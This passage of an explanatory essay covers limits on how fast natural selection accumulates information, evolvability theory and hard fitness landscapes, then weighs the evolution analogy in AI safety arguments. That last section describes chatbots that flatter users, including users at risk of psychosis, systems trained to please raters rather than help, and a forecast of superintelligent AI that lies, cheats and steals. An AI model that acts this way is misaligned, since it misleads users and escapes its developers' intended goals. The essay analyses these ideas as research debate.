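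MacKay counted each good version as one bit, which differs from the measure D. A random genome has half of its versions right by chance, so the first 40 extra good versions add only about half a bit to D. Later, when three quarters of the versions are good, another 35 add about 55 bits. But the whole climb adds 10,000 bits to D in 200 generations, an average of 50 per generation, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the conflict with Worden.

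### Worden's objection

Worden argues that MacKay's additive fitness is too unrealistic to apply to any living thing. A protein's folding is not a sum of separate contributions from its DNA bases. In a chain of chemical reactions, every enzyme has to work, so the effects of the genes at least multiply. Worden also can't see how recombination could make a variant spread faster once it exists, since the speed of its spread depends only on how much fitter its carriers are.

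Making fitness effects multiply does not by itself change anything in MacKay's model, because selection there depends only on how individuals rank in fitness. If each good version multiplies fitness by 1.01, the individuals with the most good versions are still the fittest. Recombination lets many variants spread at once, so it doesn't need to make any one of them spread faster. In Worden's example, each of the ten stages can begin only after the one before it. If they were independent improvements, they could all spread within about 130 generations.

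The objection is much stronger when the best version of one gene depends on another gene. Andrews and Salzberg (2004), in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, changed MacKay's model so that sites score in blocks. In the simplest case, a pair of sites scores a point if both have the same version, 0 or 1. If the two versions are equally common, thorough shuffling breaks up the matching pairs that selection favours, as in the earlier two-gene example, and the population makes no progress. If one version is slightly more common, their equations imply that its excess over one half grows by about 1.1% per generation in a genome of 10,000 sites. At that rate, the excess takes about 300 generations to grow from 1 to 25 percentage points.

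So recombination can lose its advantage when genes interact, as Worden suspected, but rates above one bit don't require fitness to be strictly additive. How well the model applies to a particular trait depends on that trait's genetics. Hledík and colleagues point out that many traits depend on a large number of genes with small effects, which is the favourable case. Cohen and Kessler, in *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, found a large advantage for bacteria that exchange genes with their surroundings, but also assumed additive fitness.

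### How much information selection can maintain

Selection also has to keep mutation from erasing stored information. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much information a mammal's genome could hold. He argued that each harmful mutation must eventually cause one death or one failure to reproduce. In each generation, mammals can sustain roughly one bit of selection, and about one base in 10⁸ mutates. On these figures, selection can protect about 10⁸ bases, which hold 25 megabytes at two bits per base.

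Yudkowsky then simulated a sexual population in which each pair had four children and the better half survived. The results didn't match the argument. Wei Dai, a reader who rewrote the program, found that the amount of information grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but not the general idea of a limit, noting that species don't seem to gain thousands of bits per generation.

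The calculation failed because one death can remove many mutations. Suppose individuals carry 157 harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of √157, or 12.5. If the half with the most mutations die, the survivors carry on average 0.8 × 12.5 = 10 fewer than the whole group did. Selection can therefore cancel out ten new harmful mutations per child, although only one child in two dies.

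Watkins derives the inverse-square rule, showing that capacity approaches 0.115/u² bits with thorough shuffling and survival of the better half, where u is the mutation rate per site. If u is 0.001, that is 115,000 bits. If selection instead maintains identical copies of one short genome, the limit is 0.69/u, or 690 bits. Asexual populations can exceed this limit, but their capacity grows only with the logarithm of population size. Reaching the 115,000-bit capacity requires a population above about 250 and a genome with far more than 40,000 sites, each only slightly biased towards its better version.

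At the human mutation rate, Watkins's formula gives a capacity far above the 6 billion bits that would fit in the genome. The mutation rate therefore doesn't prove that most of our DNA is meaningless. The formula doesn't prove that most of it is meaningful either, because it assumes that selection ranks individuals perfectly and gives only the amount of information selection could maintain, not the amount it has stored.

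### The bound of Hledík, Barton and Tkačik

Hledík and colleagues prove a general limit on the rate at which information can accumulate:

increase in D per generation ≤ kN × C.

Here D compares the possible states of the whole population with and without selection, and it is never smaller than the information in a genotype. N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, averaged over the states the population might be in. In a given state it is

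C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g,

where x_g is the frequency of genotype g and w_g is its relative fitness. If half of the population leaves all the offspring, their relative fitness is 2 and C is one bit. When selection is weak, C is about 0.72 times the variance in relative fitness.

The factor N appears because C measures how much selection changes the choice of one parent, and a new generation requires N such choices, or 2N with sex. If the variance in relative fitness is 0.01, C is 0.0072 bits. A sexual population of 10,000 could then gain up to 144 bits per generation.

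A population gets close to this limit only when selection on each gene is weak. The table gives approximate figures for a beneficial allele that starts as a single copy in an asexual population of 100 and then either takes over or disappears. The cost is the total over all generations.

| Advantage of the allele | Chance of taking over | Information gained (bits) | Total cost C (bits) | Information per unit of cost |
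|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1% | 2.3% | 0.009 | 0.00009 | 95 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.5 | 0.012 | 43 |
| only carriers reproduce | 100% | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1 |

Strong selection gains more information from each allele, but at a much higher cost. It makes the allele spread more surely and also faster, but only the final outcome counts as stored information. Much of the cost comes after the allele is common and unlikely to disappear. Hledík and colleagues conclude that Kimura and Worden found much tighter limits because they left out chance. When chance is left out, selection gains about one bit per unit of cost.

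Weak selection is also the most efficient at maintaining information. In one simulation, 40 individuals each had 1,000 genes, every gene had two versions, and each good version raised fitness by 1%. Selection kept 88 bits of information in the phenotype, less than a tenth of a bit per gene, and this required only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. Organisms without recombination maintained less information with the same amount of selection.

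The bound would allow humans to gain 600 million bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity, in a million generations at a cost of 0.03 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong and some adaptations were later reversed. Worden uses the lower limit to argue that the human brain differs from other primates' by at most a few percent of its design. The higher bound removes the support for that argument but doesn't show that its conclusion is wrong.

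### Information received and information kept

The information in a genome differs from the information that births and deaths provide about fitness. Ogbunugafor, Mian and colleagues (2022) treat the Moran model of selection and drift as an algorithm for learning which genotype is fitter and compare it with a Bayesian learner.

For example, suppose that two types each make up half of a population of 100, and that one is 1% fitter, but we don't know which. The fitter type takes over with a probability of 62%, so learning which one took over gives us only 0.04 bits of information about which was fitter. Someone who had recorded every birth could infer about twice as much, because the record excludes the effect of random deaths, but the population contains no such record.

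In MacKay's model, if 100 of 200 children survive, the list of survivors can contain up to 196 bits of information. A genome of 10,000 sites gains at most about 55 of those bits when three quarters of its sites have the good version. The other bits identify which individuals survived, and recombination breaks up those individuals' genotypes.

A gradient gives much more information at once. On MacKay's landscape it has 10,000 slopes, one for each site, and the sign of each slope shows which version is better at that site. The table compares several ways of finding the best genome.

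| Search | What it needs for 10,000 sites |
|---|---|
| Gradient | one gradient, which takes about as much computing as three evaluations |
| Changing one site at a time | 10,001 evaluations |
| Selection with thorough recombination | about 200 generations |
| Selection with mutation alone | about 10,000 generations |

No search that receives only scores could match the gradient here. A whole-number score from 0 to 10,000 contains at most 13.3 bits, so learning the right version of each of 10,000 sites takes at least about 750 evaluations. Selection gets even less from each organism, at most one bit, because the organism either survives or doesn't.

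The example favours the gradient because the slopes are the same everywhere. On a curved landscape, the slopes change as the search moves, so it has to recompute them. Computing 10,000 slopes also doesn't give the search 10,000 bits of lasting information, because successive gradients repeat much of the same information and each step stores only part of it.

### Valiant's definition of evolvability

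Selection accumulates information slowly, and it may also be unable to find some useful adaptations. The survey *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) describes a method, proposed by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, for deciding what selection can find in a realistic time. He treats an organism as a function that turns conditions into a response. The conditions might be n yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is cold or whether sugar is present, and the response might be to switch a gene on (+1) or off (−1).

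For each combination of conditions there is an ideal response. An organism's performance is the average of its own response multiplied by the ideal one, which is 1 if it is always right and 0 if it is right half the time. Evolution then repeats three steps:

- The current organism produces a limited number of mutants.
- Each mutant's performance on a limited sample of conditions is measured.
- A mutant that does noticeably better replaces its parent. If there is none, a roughly neutral one does.

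A class of ideal functions is evolvable if some scheme of mutation can get close to any function in the class, from any starting point, within a limited number of generations, mutants and samples. These numbers can grow no faster than some fixed power of n and of the inverse of the permitted error, so n³ is acceptable but 2ⁿ is not. The scheme can be any efficient procedure, even one unlike real mutation, so a proof that a class is not evolvable applies to a very wide range of possible organisms.

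Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolvability is equivalent to a restricted form of learning, in which the learner can make only correlational statistical queries (*Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs*, 2020). In each query, the learner chooses a function G(x) of the conditions, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of G(x) times the right response, to within some tolerance (*Classification Under Misspecification*, 2020). It might learn, for instance, how strongly the right response correlates with cold weather, but never the right response on a particular day.

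One direction of the proof is simple. A mutant's performance is the answer to a correlational query with the mutant's own response as G, so a learner with access to such queries can imitate evolution. For the other direction, Feldman first turns each query into a question about whether a correlation exceeds a threshold, then designs mutants whose success depends on the answer. The surviving mutant's genome records the answer, and the next mutants can depend on that answer.

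*Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proves that the equivalence still holds if the ideal function changes slowly enough. *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (Yu and Zhou, 2009) lists two useful kinds of rule as evolvable when their conditions follow a known distribution: conjunctions (such as "respond only if it is cold and dark") and weighted votes among the conditions. It also argues that both are evolvable under every distribution, but Feldman proved in 2011 that this is false for conjunctions.

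### Why parity functions are out of reach

A parity function depends on whether the number of true conditions in some set is odd or even. A hallway light with several switches works this way, because flipping any one switch turns the light on or off. If all combinations of conditions are equally common, an organism that computes the parity of the wrong set gives the right response exactly half the time, even if the set is wrong by only one condition, so being nearly right has no advantage.

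With n conditions there are 2ⁿ possible sets. For any function G, the squares of its correlations with all the parity functions add up to at most 1. If the tolerance is 0.01, no more than 10,000 parity functions can have a detectable correlation with G, so a query that returns zero rules out only those 10,000. For 100 conditions there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, so the search could need about 10²⁶ queries.

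The task is easy for a learner that sees individual examples. Each example gives one equation about which conditions belong to the set, and slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough to solve for all of them. Selection can't do this because an organism's success depends on its responses averaged over many situations.

A gradient of average performance doesn't help either. If h is the organism's response and f the ideal one, the slope of the mean squared error for a parameter θ is

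2E[h × ∂h/∂θ] − 2E[f × ∂h/∂θ].

Only the second term depends on the ideal function, and it is a correlational query with G proportional to ∂h/∂θ. A gradient with a million entries therefore answers a million such queries at once, which saves a great deal of time but is still negligible compared with 10²⁶. (Exact gradients for individual examples can contain more information.)

### Landscapes where peaks are too far away

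Selection can also fail when the target is close by. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* proves that on some landscapes, the expected time to find a target sequence grows exponentially with the sequence's length, even if the population starts only a few mutations away. One example is a flat landscape with a single peak. A population far from the peak has no slope to follow, and many more mutations lead away from the target than towards it.

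Even when fitness rises at every step towards a peak, the path can be long. Suppose there are three genes, fitness rises along the path 000 → 001 → 011 → 111 → 110, and the other three genotypes are less fit than all of these. The peak differs from the start in only two genes, but each genotype on the way has just one fitter neighbour, so the population has to take four steps. With seven genes, a path like this can have 50 steps.

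Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, shows that such detours can arise from simple interactions. In the NK model of fitness landscapes, the contribution of each of N genes to fitness depends on its own version and those of K other genes. If K is 0, fitness is additive, and a population with two versions of each gene reaches the peak in at most N steps. If K is 2 or more, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. Here a peak is any genotype that no single mutation improves, so even a low local peak can take too many steps to reach.

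The proof converts a known hard problem, a puzzle with weighted logical conditions, into a fitness landscape so that uphill paths in one correspond exactly to uphill paths in the other. Kaznatcheev also concludes that if no algorithm can always find a local optimum in polynomial time, as most computer scientists assume, then no evolutionary process can reach a local peak in a reasonable time on every landscape with K = 2. This includes processes that recombine genes or jump downhill.

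The equivalent of a gradient on such a landscape is a list of how much each single mutation would change fitness. With this list, a population could avoid trying harmful mutations, but its path wouldn't be shorter, because if every uphill path is exponentially long, the steepest one is too. The broader result applies to any efficient algorithm, including one that knows the formula for fitness.

These are worst cases, and other landscapes have short paths to a peak. Kaznatcheev's work may explain why some populations keep improving in a constant environment. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a simulator for testing this idea on easy and hard landscapes. It also mentions Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli*, in which the bacteria were still becoming fitter after tens of thousands of generations.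 But a slow rise in fitness could also mean that useful mutations are rare, so the experiment alone can't show that the landscape is hard.

Very long paths must also consist mostly of tiny improvements. Suppose that no genotype is more than twice as fit as the starting one. At most 69 steps can raise fitness by 1% or more, and on a path of a billion steps the average gain is less than a billionth. In a population of a million, genetic drift would outweigh selection on such small differences. A population that took only steps of at least 1% would stop after at most 69 steps. No single mutation could then raise its fitness by 1% or more, but the nearest peak might still be a billion steps away.

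## What the comparison supports in arguments about AI training

Selection favoured those of our ancestors who left the most descendants, yet few people today try to have as many children as they can. Some writers on AI safety infer that training a neural network on an objective does not necessarily make the network pursue that objective. The best-known recent version of this argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect a superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. Critics reply that selection and AI training are too different for us to learn much about one from the other. The differences matter more for some steps of the argument than for others.

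| Step | Does it need selection to resemble gradient descent? |
|---|---|
| 1. Among our ancestors, genes spread if their carriers left more descendants. | no |
| 2. Those genes produced people who mostly want other things, such as tasty food, sex and friendship. | no |
| 3. So a process that favours systems for their results can produce a capable system with some other goal. | no |
| 4. Training also changes a network according to its results, and different goals can lead to the same results in training. | only in that both respond to results |
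| 5. The causes that separated human goals from reproduction also operate in AI training. | yes |

Steps 1 to 4 support the claim that a trained network could acquire a goal nobody intended. The claim that it probably will acquire one also requires either step 5 or evidence about AI that doesn't come from evolution.

### Why the outcome is possible

Suppose raters score two versions of a chatbot, one that aims to help people and one that aims to please the raters. If both versions give the same answer to every training question, they get the same score. We can't infer the chatbot's aim from the gradient, because it describes only how the score on those questions would change. If the versions differ on 1% of the questions, because the raters dislike the helpful answer, training favours the version that aims to please them. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* (2025), part of the book's online supplement,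 argues that real training data are ambiguous in this way.

The ambiguity is the same whether a search receives gradients, scores or rankings, so the dispute over whether mutation and selection are equivalent to stochastic gradient descent has little bearing on it. Oliver Sourbut, who proved one of the equivalence results, thinks the main lesson of the comparison is that selecting for systems that achieve something doesn't necessarily produce systems that want it. Sourbut never thought this conclusion needed the proof. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects the comparison for most purposes but accepts it for this one. In a 2023 reply to the forum question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), Byrnes called evolution a "perfectly fine example" of the fact that a system trained on a reward need not have that reward as its goal, or even know what it is.

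The argument also does not depend on selection maximising fitness, because steps 1 and 2 require only that some genes spread because of their effects on reproduction. But if selection has no fixed objective, it is misleading to say that humans failed to adopt evolution's objective.

Some critics dispute that humans are a failure by evolution's standard. In an earlier essay, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell counts copies of human genes and puts our success at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. His count shows that a mismatch in goals need not ruin the results, but it doesn't contradict step 2, which is about what people want. The count is also weak evidence that selection among humans achieved anything, because mean relative fitness is 1 however large the population grows.

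The verdict also depends on how we describe the objective. If people one day replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, would they still be passing on their genes? *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that selection acts on units of heredity, whatever they are made of, which suggests that the answer is yes. We can't check this against a written objective, because evolution has none, whereas a developer can at least say what objective she meant.

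### Why Soares and Yudkowsky think it likely

Soares and Yudkowsky base their case for likelihood on a proposed mechanism. Squirrels store nuts because they have an urge to, probably without knowing that winter is coming. A squirrel that wanted only to pass on its genes and stored nuts as part of a plan might do better, but it would need a brain that understood winter, food and mating. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters before they had such a brain, and an urge was much easier for mutation and selection to produce.

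Human tastes have a similar history. Genes could more easily connect the taste of sugar to an existing reward system than connect that system to the concept of nutrition. Sweetness was a good proxy for nutrition while sweet food was scarce, but it stopped being one once people could manufacture whatever tasted best.

According to Soares and Yudkowsky, gradient descent also tends to strengthen whatever improves behaviour soonest, even if this builds in drives that nobody intended. Their main AI example is flattery, which training often rewarded in chatbots. Some chatbots kept flattering users who were at risk of psychosis, whereas a system that flattered only when it expected this to help would have stopped. The example is useful because it doesn't depend on evolution, though it shows an unwanted habit more clearly than it shows a long-term goal.

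The mechanism fits squirrels better than it fits language models. The squirrel acquired its urge before it could understand the reason for it, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal about helpfulness from text before developers start rewarding it for being helpful. In principle, training could attach the model's motivation to the concept of helpfulness. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), Soares and Yudkowsky reply that understanding a motive is different from having it. A model can predict friendly behaviour without being friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk. Their reply shows that having the right concept is not enough, but not that training will fail to make use of it.

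Soares and Yudkowsky also argue that the differences between selection and gradient descent make human-like values less likely in AI. The human genome holds at most 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, so it has no room for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. Genes that made people care about honesty and friendship were a more compact way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent is under much less pressure to find compact solutions. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, over 1,000 times as much as the genome. Such a model has room for a vast number of separate patterns of friendly conversation without any underlying friendliness.

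The contrast in storage is sound. The claim that selection on our ancestors could accumulate only a handful of bits per generation is less secure, because the bound of Hledík, Barton and Tkačik allows well over a hundred in a moderately large population. The argument also limits its proponents, because if gradient descent finds such different solutions, the human case is weaker evidence about which goals it will produce, including bad ones.

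Sourbut argues that specific evidence about neural networks should easily outweigh the comparison with natural selection on specific questions, such as how a particular network generalises. But such evidence is hard to get for systems that don't exist yet, and for those Sourbut considers natural selection one reasonable starting point.

### Learning that is lost at death

Quintin Pope objects that evolution adjusts genomes, while most learning happens within lifetimes. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), an earlier essay, is mainly a reply to Soares's 2022 forecast. Soares expected an AI's abilities to spread suddenly to many new fields, as human abilities grew suddenly on an evolutionary timescale, while its good behaviour failed to carry over.

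Pope attributes the jump in human abilities to culture, which preserves some of the learning that evolution otherwise discards. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while selection adjusts the genome once. In most animals, nearly everything the brain has learned is lost at death. Even if human culture saves only one part in 10,000, and each update is worth no more than one generation of selection, culture gains information about 100,000 times as fast as the genome does. AI developers have no comparable store of discarded learning to recover, because they already spend most of their computing power on training one large model rather than millions of small models that they then delete.

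The same structure undermines a common description of human values, on which evolution trained us in the ancestral environment and then deployed us in the modern one. Pope points out that brains learn throughout life, so a hunter-gatherer and a modern office worker are the products of two different training runs. A child who grows up with ice cream learns to like it by eating it and being rewarded by her own brain. To repeat what evolution did, a developer would have to do three things:

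- build a system that learns by an internal objective which makes no mention of what the developer wants
- give that internal learning billions of times as much optimisation as the outer training process
- let it run without supervision or correction.

Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this, and concludes that human evolution gives no reason to expect extreme failures of generalisation in AI.

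This is a strong objection to step 5 and to any forecast that simply extrapolates from the human case, but it does not affect step 3. Hunter-gatherers had no concept of reproductive success, so it wasn't their goal either, and the gap between what selection favoured and what people wanted existed before the environment changed. Pope accepts that AI could still advance suddenly, for example by doing AI research or collecting its own training data, but regards these as different mechanisms that researchers can study directly.

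### Evolution as the author of a learning algorithm

Byrnes reaches a similar view of the comparison by asking what in AI corresponds to evolution. The earlier essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) proposes different counterparts.

| In humans | In AI |
|---|---|
| the genome | the code for training and running a model |
| learning during life | training |
| an adult's thoughts and actions | the trained model's behaviour |
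| evolution | at most, an automated search over a few settings |

On this view, evolution produced a learning algorithm and some innate drives, and the algorithm produced the mind. Engineers play evolution's role when they write the code. Byrnes expects them to keep writing it themselves, because automated search works best for programs that are complicated but take little compute to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles, and a single test can occupy a large computer for weeks.

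The counterpart of an AI's reward is then the brain's own reward, not reproductive success. People don't simply pursue that reward either. As Byrnes notes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), someone can have no desire to take cocaine even though it would be highly rewarding. But given enough time and technology, cultures seem to drift towards things that trigger innate rewards more directly, from ice cream to video games. Human learning therefore also supports the claim that a system's goals can differ from its training signal, but it suggests that the two remain connected.

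Byrnes retells the evolutionary story with a designer to keep what is useful in it. A demigod called Ev wants humans to have high inclusive fitness. She writes their learning algorithm, gives them drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago and leaves. When she returns, she finds contraceptives, weight-loss drugs and people exploring imaginary landscapes on a screen. The drives she gave them still work as she built them, but humans have invented options she never considered. Byrnes expects AI to do the same if it can generate ideas, judge them and build on the good ones without help, because it will keep changing its own circumstances. In January 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available models could not yet develop ideas in this way to any significant degree.

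Unlike Ev, developers can watch their systems, correct them and inspect their internal workings. One reader of Byrnes's essay adds that language models learn from an enormous record of what people approve of and why, which is far more detailed than a few drives. Byrnes thinks supervision is an important difference but doubts that it will last, because people will want AI that works without them. Testing before release can't cover situations that the AI will create only later. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (September 2025) combines the two critics' views. It agrees with Pope that current AI training lacks the particular reserve that drove the human jump, but still treats Ev's absence as a useful warning.

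### Which differences matter

We can separate the effects of a search method from those of the thing it adjusts by changing one at a time. If a company trained its chatbot with an evolution strategy instead of backpropagation, training might take far longer, but raters would still reward pleasing answers, and their scores still wouldn't distinguish help from flattery. Similarly, humans might have evolved much sooner if natural selection had used the exact gradient of reproductive success for every gene, but each child would still have been born with drives and learned most of her desires from experience.

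| Difference | What it affects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients or scores | mostly speed | Both describe only the measured objective, though two methods can reach equal scores with different side effects. |
| Fixed or changing objective | likelihood | Developers can hold an objective constant, or revise it when they see a bad result. Old drives can outlast the conditions that favoured them. |
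| Genome or the mind's own parameters | likelihood, probably the most | Training can change learned concepts and motives directly. Genes influence them only through development and experience. |
| Information per step | speed, and which goals are likely | More information allows finer correction, but also more ways to look good without the intended goal. |

Despite these differences, training could still produce an unintended goal. Direct control over a network's parameters probably makes this less likely than one would expect from human evolution, provided that developers reward the right behaviour and can recognise it. The larger amount of information used in training could make it more or less likely.

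Human evolution is also only one case, which is enough to refute the claim that a system always adopts the objective that shaped it but can't show how often systems fail to. Estimates of how often this happens in AI have to come mainly from evidence about AI systems, and critics of the comparison differ widely on what that evidence implies. Pope was fairly optimistic in 2023. Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), expects superintelligent AI to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its ends, unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it.
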